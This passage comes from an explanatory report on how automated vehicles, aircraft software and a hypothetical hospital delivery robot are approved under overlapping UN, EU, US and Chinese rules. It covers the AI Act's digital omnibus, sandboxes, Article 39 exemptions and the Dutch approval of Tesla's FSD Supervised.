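China helped draft the GTR, along with the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, according to People's Daily Online's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Its representative told a UN working party that the corresponding Chinese regulation builds on the draft GTR but adds more detailed provisions. A car built only to meet the GTR could therefore still fail in China. Vorano (2026), in *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles*, reports that Canada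 will have to write its own rules within the next few years.

Traffic law also remains national or local. The UN texts require the system to obey the rules wherever it operates, so the same clause can require different behaviour on each side of a border. Whether the system caused a crash may also depend on local law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal under which a manufacturer must find the root cause of any collision during its road tests and fix whatever in the system contributed to it before approval. For collisions after release, the proposal refers to the law of the country where they happen.

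The treaties do not settle who pays for a crash. In Britain, the victim can claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Belgian and German law divide responsibility in other ways. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, states that users should not become responsible while the system is driving. It also calls for a consistent definition of the "fallback user", the person some systems may prompt to take over.

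Data rules restrict where a company can store and send the recordings its cars make. China treats street video that shows faces or number plates as "important data", which a company must store in China and can export only after a security assessment. EU law limits transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection. A company may therefore be unable to collect all its recordings in one place to retrain a pedestrian detector, or to show one country's authority the raw evidence from another.

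Some restrictions have nothing to do with how well the car drives. Sidley suggests that the GTR could help American and Chinese companies enter each other's markets. But a US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars automated driving software from companies with sufficiently close ties to China, starting with model year 2027 cars, however strong the evidence that the software is safe.

### How far can one approval travel?

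Under mutual recognition, countries normally accept an approval granted by another country's authority without assessing the evidence again. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the expertise requirements also applied to authorities that only receive approvals, and the British representative replied that they applied only to those that grant them. This spares small countries from hiring specialists in neural networks. However, dozens of countries may depend on one authority's judgement of a safety case, and a manufacturer can choose where to apply. Clear tests would limit how lenient an authority could be.

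If a country finds that cars on its roads differ from the approved type, it can stop their sale until the manufacturer corrects them. This power helps less if every car matches the approved type but the authority was wrong to approve that type.

Recognition also depends on the version of the regulation. A country may keep granting approvals under an earlier version, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that other countries may reject them. The UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the driverless rules, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group's work list includes remote assistance, mutual recognition of safety management systems, and systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. The definition of a road user is also unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records a proposal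 to include animals, and some experts asked in response whether cars would then have to react to insects.

An approval that relies on an exemption for new technology is harder to extend to other countries. For instance, the Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised driving system did not automatically bind the rest of the EU.

### Aviation keeps a second check

Aviation authorities accept each other's work selectively. Under a US-EU agreement in force since 2011, the authority in the manufacturer's home territory certifies an aircraft first. The other authority then validates that decision. It accepts familiar features with little or no technical review and looks more closely at those that are new, unusual or especially important for safety.

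This arrangement depends on trust, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 damaged that trust. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, but EASA carried out its own review and waited until January 2021 to do the same.

Both the FAA and EASA treat a neural network as new technology, so its manufacturer should expect a second review. The FAA puts more weight on the finished model, and EASA on the data and training behind it. A company could therefore arrive in Europe with test results that convinced the FAA but no record of who labelled the training images or how the labels were checked. It can run more tests later but may be unable to reconstruct those records, so it should keep them from the start, even if its first customer is American.

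EASA starts from general rules and the FAA from individual projects, so a company may have to commit to a design before it knows what both will accept. The validation procedure lets the two agencies reach different conclusions about the same network. Under the 1958 Agreement, a receiving country would normally have no chance to reach a different conclusion before the car went on sale.

### Designing one system for several countries

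Where two rules differ only in strictness, engineers can design for the stricter one. American rules allow rear indicators to be red or amber, and UN rules require amber, so a car with amber indicators can satisfy both. Choosing the stricter rule has little downside for a lamp, but it may have side effects for driving behaviour. For example, a car that keeps the longest following distance required anywhere would encourage other drivers to cut in front of it in a city where people usually leave smaller gaps.

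Some differences need regional software. In most of the United States a car may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City it may do so only where a sign allows it, and in Germany only at a special green arrow. The Alliance argues that keeping a different software version for every jurisdiction is not feasible. A company could reduce the work by using one program that looks up local rules on a map. A dozen rules that can each be on or off produce 4,096 possible combinations, but the company needs to test only those that occur where its cars drive.

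Looking up each country's rules is harder when one trained model does all the driving. If the model learned to turn right on red from American recordings, it has no setting that an engineer can switch off for Germany. The company could retrain it or add a separate check that blocks the turn. In a paper for the UN group, Japan lists related worries about these models, including how hard it is to see how they make decisions and to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes identifying the issues before considering specific requirements.

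Regional versions also divide the safety evidence. The fleet discussed earlier needed about 69 weeks to cover RAND's 275 million death-free miles. If half its cars ran a German version and half an American one, each version would need about 138 weeks, unless the assessor counted miles driven by one version toward the other. Counting them is easier to justify if the versions differ only in a table of traffic rules than if the company trained a separate network for each country.

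In other cases the system stays the same but the company has to prove the same thing repeatedly. One proposal before the UN working party would require the same authority to certify a manufacturer's management systems and approve its vehicles. Three industry associations object that a company with approvals from several authorities would then need two or three certificates for the same management system. A supplier that sells one driving system to several carmakers faces a similar problem, because assessors may have to examine the system again in each type of vehicle. The United Kingdom has suggested approving the driving system as a separate unit. It acknowledges that this could make legal responsibility unclear and that companies might withhold information from each other.

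Common rules should remove some of this work. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir expects them to help prevent the fragmented approaches that have burdened developers. But they may also create new duplication. In the United States, the Alliance fears that manufacturers would have to report the same crash twice, under the GTR and under NHTSA's existing orders.

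True contradictions, where obeying one rule means breaking another, are rarer. The draft GTR required a car to remain stationary after a collision until a road safety agent directed it to move. Texas law requires drivers to move their cars off a city freeway's main lanes after an accident if they can do so safely. The GTR also requires cars to obey traffic law, so if the United States adopted the draft wording unchanged, a driverless car that crashed in the main lanes of a Dallas freeway but could still drive safely would break the GTR whether it stayed or moved. Better drafting, such as an exception for local law, could solve this.

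Engineers can do less about conflicting duties over data. Suppose a robotaxi kills someone in Wuhan, and NHTSA orders the manufacturer to hand over its recording of the crash because the same software runs in American cars. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Lawyers might dispute whether NHTSA is such a body. If it is, and China refuses approval, the manufacturer must break one country's law or persuade one of the governments to back down.

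## What happens when several laws cover one product?

A product sold in only one market may still have to comply with several laws there. One example is a wheeled robot that carries medicines, laundry and blood samples around European hospitals. It uses cameras and a trained network to detect people so that it can stop before hitting them. The table lists the EU laws that matter most for its design.

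| Law | Why it covers the robot | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | the robot moves under its own power and could injure someone | from 20 January 2027, in place of the older directive |
| AI Act | a trained network performs a safety function | through AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | the robot contains software and connects to a network | reporting duties since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
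| Radio Equipment Directive | the robot uses Wi-Fi | since 2016, with cybersecurity requirements since August 2025 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | the cameras record identifiable patients and staff | since May 2018 |
| Medical Device Regulation | only if the manufacturer intends the robot for a medical purpose | since May 2021 |

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to design connected products securely and to keep fixing security flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. The GDPR governs the handling of personal data, so most of its duties fall on the hospital that runs the cameras. Unlike the other laws in the table, it is not a condition for the CE mark. The manufacturer takes on duties of its own if it collects the recordings to retrain its detector. Those recordings can be sensitive, since a picture of someone waiting outside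 a cancer ward may reveal information about their health.

### How the AI Act treats products that already have rules

The AI Act covers all sectors, so it overlaps with older product laws. An annex lists those laws in two sections. Section A covers products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, whose manufacturers must comply with both the AI Act and the product law. For products under Section B, almost none of the AI Act applies directly, and the EU instead writes AI requirements into the sector's own rules.

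In both sections, an AI system counts as high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of the product, and the product requires third-party assessment.

Cars and aircraft have been in Section B from the start. A carmaker therefore doesn't have to show an approval authority that its pedestrian detector complies with the AI Act. When the Commission writes detailed vehicle rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviation works the same way, and EASA's 2025 proposal for general AI requirements follows this route.

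The hospital robot was in Section A until July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, then moved machinery to Section B because the two laws might overlap when applied to the same machine. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, and give a consistent level of protection. The instruction for cars and aircraft is weaker, since it has no deadline and only requires the Commission to take the Act into account.

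The robot's manufacturer will thus have one main set of safety rules to follow, but it does not yet know what the AI part will contain.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The omnibus sets these main dates for products:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission rules on which AI Act requirements a manufacturer may skip because a Section A law already gives equal protection |
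| 2 December 2027 | duties for high-risk AI in listed uses, such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 28 January 2028 | deadline for bodies that already assess Section A products to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027), and AI requirements for machinery |

The omnibus also redefined "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not count. The robot's person detector is clearly a safety component. A network that picks the quickest route to the pharmacy is one too if a bad choice could send the robot down a staircase, even though the network seems to serve only efficiency.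 The manufacturer therefore has to analyse what happens when each network fails, regardless of how it labels the network's function.

The Radio Equipment Directive is still in Section A, so a compulsory outside check of the robot's Wi-Fi could have brought its person detector back under the full AI Act. Another change in the wording prevents this if the product needs the outside check solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

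Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels mainly gave itself more time. This criticism is largely fair for medical devices, since the requirements for high-risk systems stay much the same and start a year later. It is less fair for machinery, because manufacturers no longer have to apply two overlapping laws.

### Standards are late

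More time helps manufacturers only if they can use it to prepare, which requires harmonised standards. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development.

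The published standard can help an auditor judge whether the robot's manufacturer has sound procedures, but it does not test whether the person detector is good enough. The omnibus lets machinery manufacturers rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own, but for now this helps them very little.

The delay can also affect who assesses a product. Some Section A laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer may do this only by also following standards, or common specifications, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission adopts when standards are missing. The Council of the EU (2026) has sent the European Parliament a draft law on digitalisation and common specifications, which would amend six product regulations,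 including the one on machinery.

Standards for ordinary machinery are also changing. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) revised the list of standards for the old Machinery Directive on 4 September, less than five months before the new regulation replaces the directive.

### Adding a patient monitor

Suppose a hospital asks whether the robot could check on patients during its rounds. The manufacturer adds software that estimates a patient's breathing rate from the camera images and alerts a nurse if the rate looks dangerous. Medical device law now applies because of the new intended use, as it did when the home robot began to measure its owner's pulse. If a change in breathing rate could mean immediate danger to the patient, the software falls into class IIb, the second-highest risk class, and a notified body must assess it.

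Medical devices are still in Section A, so the AI Act will apply directly and in full to the breathing-monitoring software from August 2028. The person detector would be subject to AI requirements in machinery law instead, so the robot would contain two networks under different regimes.

The new function also changes which cybersecurity law applies. Under the omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements generally counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. But the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own security requirements, so the maker of the breathing monitor can't use this rule.

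The manufacturer could limit these effects by selling the monitor as a separate medical device that runs on the robot. It would then have to show that the rest of the robot's software cannot disturb the monitor, for instance by using up the processor time it needs. If the whole robot counts as the medical device, it must still meet any machinery safety requirements that are more specific than those for medical devices, because it is also a machine.

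### Doing the same work several times

Laws can duplicate each other, for example when they protect the robot's network connection. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to keep attackers from corrupting the safety software, the Radio Equipment Directive to protect the network and personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act to secure the whole product. The coming AI requirements should add protection against tampering with the trained model. One well-designed series of simulated attacks could supply evidence for all of them, but the manufacturer must still match the results to each set of requirements.

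This sort of duplication wastes money but doesn't make the robot less safe. Manufacturers can already reduce it by covering AI in a quality management system they run for another law. The exemptions due in August 2027 should reduce it further, but only for products under Section A, so they could benefit the breathing monitor but not the person detector.

### One term, two meanings

The two main laws, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, define "safety component" differently. In the Machinery Regulation, it is a part that the supplier sells separately and that the machine could work without. The AI Act sets neither condition. A person detector that the manufacturer builds into the robot is therefore a safety component only under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation covers built-in learning systems under a separate heading.

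That heading refers to "self-evolving behaviour", which Intertek found the regulation does not define in technical terms. If a frozen detector counts as self-evolving, it needs third-party assessment and is high-risk under the AI Act. If it doesn't, the robot may need no outside assessment, and the new AI requirements for machinery would not apply to the detector either. The detector's status under both laws could therefore depend on one vague term in machinery law. The meaning of "substantial modification", discussed earlier, also varies between laws.

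### Dates that do not match

A manufacturer that begins selling the delivery robot now will have to check the design against new rules three times in under 19 months, in January 2027, December 2027 and August 2028. Designing for all three at once would be cheaper, but nobody has yet written the AI requirements for machinery.

The laws also differ in what has to be on the market by the deadline. Under the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, each individual robot must comply with the rules in force when the manufacturer first supplies it. Under the AI Act, the rules for a high-risk system depend on when the first unit of the same type and model went on sale. A manufacturer that sells one breathing monitor in July 2028 can keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design.

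This rule gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged. A manufacturer that could replace its network with a more accurate one in 2029 might decide that the improvement isn't worth a full assessment. The omnibus limits the problem for systems intended for public authorities, because these must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Manufacturers may need legal advice on whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

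### When one duty gets in the way of another

Suppose attackers use a flaw in the robot's Wi-Fi software to drive robots into hospital equipment. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From December 2027 it must also fix such flaws without delay.

The engineers write a patch that encrypts the messages between the camera computer and the brakes. The encryption adds a tenth of a second to the robot's reaction time, so at 1.5 metres a second the robot travels another 15 centimetres before it starts to brake. If the design had only 10 centimetres to spare, the patched robot could hit someone whom the unpatched one would have missed. The manufacturer has to repeat the braking tests, and if a notified body approved the design, that body may have to approve the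 change. All this could take weeks, during which the attacks would continue.

The two laws do not strictly contradict each other. The manufacturer could tell hospitals to take the robots off the network, or it could install the patch with a lower speed limit, which would normally shorten the stopping distance by more than the patch lengthens it. It can lift the limit once the tests are complete. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from new functions, which leaves assessors less to examine. The lower speed limit works best if the manufacturer has prepared and tested it before an attack.

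A conflict over personal data is harder to avoid through design. To find out whether its software works for wheelchair users, the manufacturer needs images of them, and these may count as health data. The European Union's omnibus lets providers of AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias if no alternative, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, but a safety engineer would want to keep the images for regression tests of later versions. The manufacturer could photograph volunteers who agree to long-term storage, but the volunteers may not look much like patients on a real ward.

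### How companies handle the work

There is little research on how companies deal with such requirements in practice. Usman, Felderer and colleagues (2021), in *Compliance Requirements in Large-Scale Software Development*, studied one large software product at Ericsson, the telecommunications company. A central unit there writes general requirements for all of the company's more than 100 products. Product teams then have to work out what each requirement means for their own software.

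Eight employees took part. Six attended a three-hour workshop, where they filled in 11 forms, each describing a task, what they needed from colleagues to do it and what made it difficult. The researchers interviewed the other two, who were the person responsible for writing the requirements and the manager who tested whether products met them. They kept the testing unit out of the workshop so that everyone could speak freely.

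The participants saw interpreting the requirements as the hardest part of the work. Units sometimes read the same requirement differently and then disagreed about what they had to deliver. Some requirements conflicted, for example on security and ease of use. Development teams spent most of their capacity on features for customers and knew less about the compliance requirements than about the commercial ones.

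The study covered eight people at one company, so it can't show how common these problems are, and the researchers did not measure the time or money spent. They found the same difficulties in earlier work on railways, avionics and business processes, though most of that work was based on experience or informed opinion. At the robot's manufacturer, the security team might take "without delay" to mean tonight, while the safety team takes it to mean after the braking tests. A company would do better to agree on the meaning before an attack happens.

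### Knowledge outside the company

Suppliers may have some of the information a manufacturer needs. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examine British financial regulation, rules for online platforms, data protection law and the AI Act. They focus on agentic AI, in which the user sets a goal and the system works out how to reach it, using other programs and acting directly. Regulators assume that the company they regulate can foresee and control the risks of its activities. Reed and colleagues think agentic AI undermines this assumption, partly because the developer of the underlying model and the firms that adapted it have much of the relevant knowledge. They would keep the regulated company primarily responsible but give the developer and the other firms duties that match their contribution, knowledge and control.

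Suppose nurses could tell the robot to get a sample to the laboratory by noon, and an agent called the lift, opened doors and messaged staff. If the robot blocked an emergency exit while waiting, the hospital, the robot's manufacturer and the model's developer might each understand only part of the reason. Authorities for machinery, medical devices and data protection might all want information from the same developer, and separate investigations could produce incompatible demands. This is a good argument for coordination across sectors. The omnibus calls in general terms for the Commission and national authorities to prevent overlaps and inconsistent interpretations.

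The omnibus also strengthens the AI Act's duties on suppliers. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. Someone who turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one can ask the original provider about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless that provider has ruled out such use. The breathing monitor's manufacturer could rely on these duties, but they are not on the list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. Unless the Commission adds them, the manufacturer of a robot that only makes deliveries will have to obtain this information through its contracts.

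### Can software read the law?

If interpretation is the hardest part of compliance, software that turns legal text into engineering requirements could save a lot of work. Nair and Anish (2026), in *From Regulation to Requirements*, built such a tool with OpenAI's GPT-5. The model processes a law one clause at a time and identifies the clauses that imply software must do something. For each of these, it writes one or more requirements, with plain-language explanations and links back to the legal text.

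They tested it on 398 clauses of the GDPR and 574 of the AI Act, comparing its selections with those of six requirements engineers. It agreed with the engineers on 83% of the GDPR clauses and 80% of the AI Act clauses. Nearly all the errors were clauses it wrongly selected, 61 in the GDPR and 113 in the AI Act. The published figures imply that it missed about six relevant clauses in the GDPR and none in the AI Act, but that about 45% of the AI Act clauses it selected were irrelevant. Wrongly selecting a clause is the safer mistake, because a reader can delete an unnecessary requirement but won't notice a missing one.

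The tool wrote 1,091 requirements, which the engineers rated from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 4.60 for the GDPR and 4.45 for the AI Act, while correctness averaged 3.74 and 3.54. The tool did worst on clauses with exceptions and conditions. One requirement read only "the system shall respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4", which no programmer could implement. The tool also missed about one in seven references to other provisions. None of the engineers had formal legal training, so a lawyer might have found more errors. But GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might make fewer.

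All 25 practitioners in a separate survey said they would use the tool as a starting point, but it would leave most of the difficult work for the hospital robot undone. It produces a separate list for each law, written for software in general, so someone still has to decide which items apply to this robot and combine them. It also skips recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. It would therefore miss the rule that the sale of a single breathing monitor can exempt later copies, which is spelled out only in a recital.

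Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want to automate much more. They argue that AI systems change too fast and are too complex for human assessors to keep up. They also cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's total cost. They propose an "Inspector" that continually checks whether a system complies with the law and reports violations. A "Mechanic" then repairs the system, for instance by cleaning the training data or retraining the model, and the Inspector checks it again. If the two get stuck in a loop, the software may pause the AI system.

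Nobody has built the complete system described in the proposal. Marino and Lane suggest testing future versions on a collection of complete AI systems, each with its data, code and documents. Human experts would label each one as compliant or not. Marino and Lane acknowledge that experts may disagree about the labels and that nobody yet knows how to measure compliance with some requirements.

Overlapping laws also make the Mechanic's job harder. Suppose the Inspector finds that the breathing monitor is less accurate for patients with dark skin, and the Mechanic retrains it overnight and installs the new version. This might correct a violation of the AI Act but breach medical device law, which may require the notified body to approve the change first. A Mechanic for this robot would need to take into account every law that applies to the robot and be able to stop and wait for a human decision.

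### What still needs a lawyer

In *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, a report for the Computing Research Association, Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the written law as authoritative and any computer version of it as an aid. They think executable rules work best where requirements are precise and measurable. A program can count 24 hours from when the robot's manufacturer learns of an attack. It is harder to say when the manufacturer learned of it if a night technician noticed something strange but didn't report it until morning.

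Other decisions about the robot depend on how a court or authority would interpret a phrase. A lawyer may have to judge whether the breathing monitor makes the whole robot a medical device, whether retraining a network significantly changes the robot's design, and whether bias can ever be considered corrected in a product that keeps changing. Sometimes no interpretation works. Chaudhri and colleagues mention a provision that Utah's supreme court found "entirely inoperable" because its commands could not be reconciled. Software might have detected the contradiction earlier, but people with the authority to resolve it would still have had to decide what to do.

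## By what legal routes is a system approved when no rule fits it?

A manufacturer whose product fits no rule can wait for a new rule or ask an authority to decide on that product alone. Aviation law, American vehicle law, the AI Act and European vehicle law each have a procedure for such decisions. The procedures differ in what the manufacturer must prove and how much the public can find out before the product is in use.

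### Special conditions for aircraft

Every new aircraft model has a certification basis, the list of requirements it must meet. Most of these come from existing rules, such as those for large aeroplanes. If a design has a novel or unusual feature that the rules don't adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are additional requirements for that model. They must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment, and the applicant then has to show compliance as with any other rule. EASA has a similar power.

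Special conditions work only as well as the authority and the applicant understand how the new feature can fail. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, requiring a design that prevented uncontrolled overheating. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed in January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, and the FAA grounded American 787s within days.

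When a whole aircraft fits no category, the FAA can assemble a complete certification basis under section 21.17(b) of its certification rules, which covers "special classes" of aircraft. It did this for the Matternet M2, a four-rotor drone that carries medical samples and weighs up to 29 pounds. The FAA published criteria for the drone and issued its type certificate in September 2022, about four years after Matternet applied.

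The criteria required Matternet to describe the intended operations, much as a carmaker describes an operational design domain. If the drone lost its radio link, it had to carry out a predetermined action, such as landing. The drone also had to complete a programme of flight tests in the intended conditions without losing control or leaving its planned area. Matternet had to test all software that could affect safe flight, track every change to it and record defects. The criteria did not include the structural coverage that DO-178C requires at its stricter levels.

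This method suits software that is hard to inspect, because the authority judges the drone mainly by how it flies. It works less well where failures must be extremely rare. If a drone flies 1,000 hours without a loss of control, the formula used earlier for driverless cars gives 95% confidence only that the rate of such losses is below about three per 1,000 hours. That limit may be acceptable for a light drone over thinly populated land, but not for an aircraft with passengers.

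For an airliner with a trained component, the authority would need to examine the development process as well. *Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for aviation AI that check the input data, check the model or monitor its results. Special conditions could combine all three.

### American exemptions for vehicles without a driver

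Under self-certification, an American carmaker needs an exemption only if a vehicle fails to meet a standard. A driverless delivery vehicle may fail one because it has no mirrors. The manufacturer can petition NHTSA for a temporary exemption. It usually argues either that the exemption would help it develop or field-test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard requires, or that the vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as vehicles that comply. NHTSA publishes the petition for comment and must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. On either ground, the manufacturer may sell at most 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months, and the exemption lasts up to two years unless NHTSA renews it.

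In February 2020 NHTSA granted the first such exemption for a driverless vehicle, Nuro's R2, which carries groceries, has no seats and travels at up to 25 miles an hour. The agency waived requirements for mirrors and a standard windscreen, and a rule that the rear-view camera image must switch off when the vehicle drives forward. In return, Nuro had to report on how the vehicles performed and inform the communities where it used them.

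None of the three waived requirements concerns driving ability. No federal standard tests whether software can recognise a pedestrian, so Nuro needed no exemption for its driving software. NHTSA could influence that software only through the conditions it attached to the exemption, such as the reports. A car with ordinary controls and the same software would not have needed an exemption.

NHTSA also has no firm deadline for deciding on exemption petitions. General Motors petitioned in 2022 for an exemption for a shuttle without a steering wheel, and abandoned the vehicle in 2024 while still waiting for an answer. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox instead certified its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA investigated whether Zoox was entitled to do so, then closed the investigation in August 2025 and gave the company a different type of exemption, for demonstrations.

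### Sandboxes under the AI Act

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial, and taking part in one is not approval. Under the AI Act, a company developing an AI system can apply to a national authority to join one. The two agree on a plan for what the company will test, under what conditions and for how long, and the authority advises on how the Act's requirements apply. At the end, the authority writes an exit report. A notified body must give the report favourable weight when it assesses the product, but it must still carry out the assessment.

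A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for breaches during the trial. It remains liable for any injuries it causes. The authority can stop the tests if it finds a significant risk that the company cannot reduce.

The breathing monitor on the hospital robot would be a good candidate for a sandbox. Its manufacturer could find out early what evidence of accuracy an assessor will expect for patients with different skin tones, but it would still need approval under medical device law. Sandboxes offer less to carmakers. For products in Section B of the Act's annex, which include cars and now machinery, the sandbox provisions apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the AI requirements.

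Every member state originally had to have a sandbox by August 2026, but the digital omnibus extended the deadline. Spain started early and chose 12 projects in 2025.

### Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation

Regulation (EU) 2018/858 governs type approval in the EU. Its Chapter VII, *New Technologies or New Concepts*, allows approval of a vehicle or system that is incompatible with one or more existing rules. Under Article 39, the manufacturer must explain why the new technology conflicts with those rules, describe its effects on safety and the environment, and present test results proving that it is at least as safe and clean as technology that complies with them.

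Several authorities then take part in the decision:

1. The manufacturer applies to one national authority. If the authority finds the proof sufficient, it can grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It must send the file to the European Commission and the other member states.
2. Other countries may accept the provisional approval on their own territory, but don't have to.
3. The Commission decides whether to authorise the approval for the whole EU, after a vote in a committee of the member states. At least 15 of the 27 countries must support it, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.
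4. The Commission can attach restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles. An authorised approval lasts at least 36 months.

If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later. Vehicles built under it before then can still go on sale in countries that had accepted it.

Article 40 requires the Commission to start updating the conflicting rules as soon as it authorises an exemption. If the conflict is with a UN regulation, the Commission must propose an amendment in Geneva. One manufacturer's exemption can therefore lead to a rule that applies to everyone.

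### Tesla's supervised driving system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's FSD Supervised (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). FSD stood for "Full Self-Driving", but the system is driver assistance. It steers, brakes, accelerates and changes lanes, while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. According to RDW, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check where the driver is looking, and the car temporarily disables the system if the driver repeatedly fails to pay attention.

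Much of this falls under UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, explained where the system departs from existing rules. Tesla's evidence page, *Article 39*, lists the company's studies by exemption. The table combines Traficom's explanation with Tesla's list.

| Function or feature | Position under existing rules |
|---|---|
| Steering and speed control with the driver's hands on the wheel | covered by Regulation 171 |
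| Hands-free driving on motorways | possible under existing rules, but Tesla lists an exemption for manoeuvres that the car begins itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel |
| Hands-free driving on other roads | needed Article 39 |
| Following the speed of other traffic when the speed limit is uncertain | needed Article 39 |
| One trained system in place of separate functions | needed individual exemptions, because the rules assume separate functions |

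RDW pointed out that BMW already had an approval for hands-free driving on motorways, and that Ford had obtained one through Article 39. Tesla's system also works in cities and on rural roads. The *Briefing* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, explains that this is harder because a driver at a roundabout or pedestrian crossing may have almost no time to correct a manoeuvre that the car has begun by itself.

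### What the Dutch authority tested

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* was published after the Dutch transport minister answered questions in parliament on 16 June. RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months. Its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. They compared the cars that had it with recent Teslas that didn't, checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed Tesla's statistics.

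The investigation was substantial, but 1.8 million kilometres is a short distance for measuring serious harm. At the American rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause fewer than one reported injury over that distance. Any statistical case that the system was at least as safe as the existing rules require must have relied on more frequent events, such as minor collisions or lapses of attention.

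Some of Tesla's published evidence is of this sort. The company reports 99% fewer minor collisions in motorway lane changes than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. In a second study, of 513 million lane changes in North America, it found that the car had warned the driver to pay attention shortly before 2.5% of them. That study used the North American driver monitoring system, and RDW warned in April that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so the study provides little evidence about European drivers. Both figures come from software supervised by a human, so they cannot show how it would perform unsupervised.

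By the time of the June explanation, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". At RAND's rates, human drivers would have caused about 11 reported injuries and 0.16 deaths over that distance. RDW did not define "relevant". If it covers every injury, the record is encouraging, though drivers choose when to switch the system on. The record provides almost no evidence about deaths, because so few would be expected.

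The authority also changed its description of the system from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June, which is closer to the legal test. In the meantime, it had started requiring Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

### Doubts in other countries

ETSC (2026) reported that Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had recognised the Dutch approval by 12 June. But the Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour.

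Correspondence quoted in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* shows that other regulators had doubts before and after the approval. In January the Finnish official Jukka Juhola questioned whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Five days after the Dutch decision, Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency wrote that he was "quite surprised" that the system could exceed the speed limit. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that by June the Swedish authority wanted the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed this ability.

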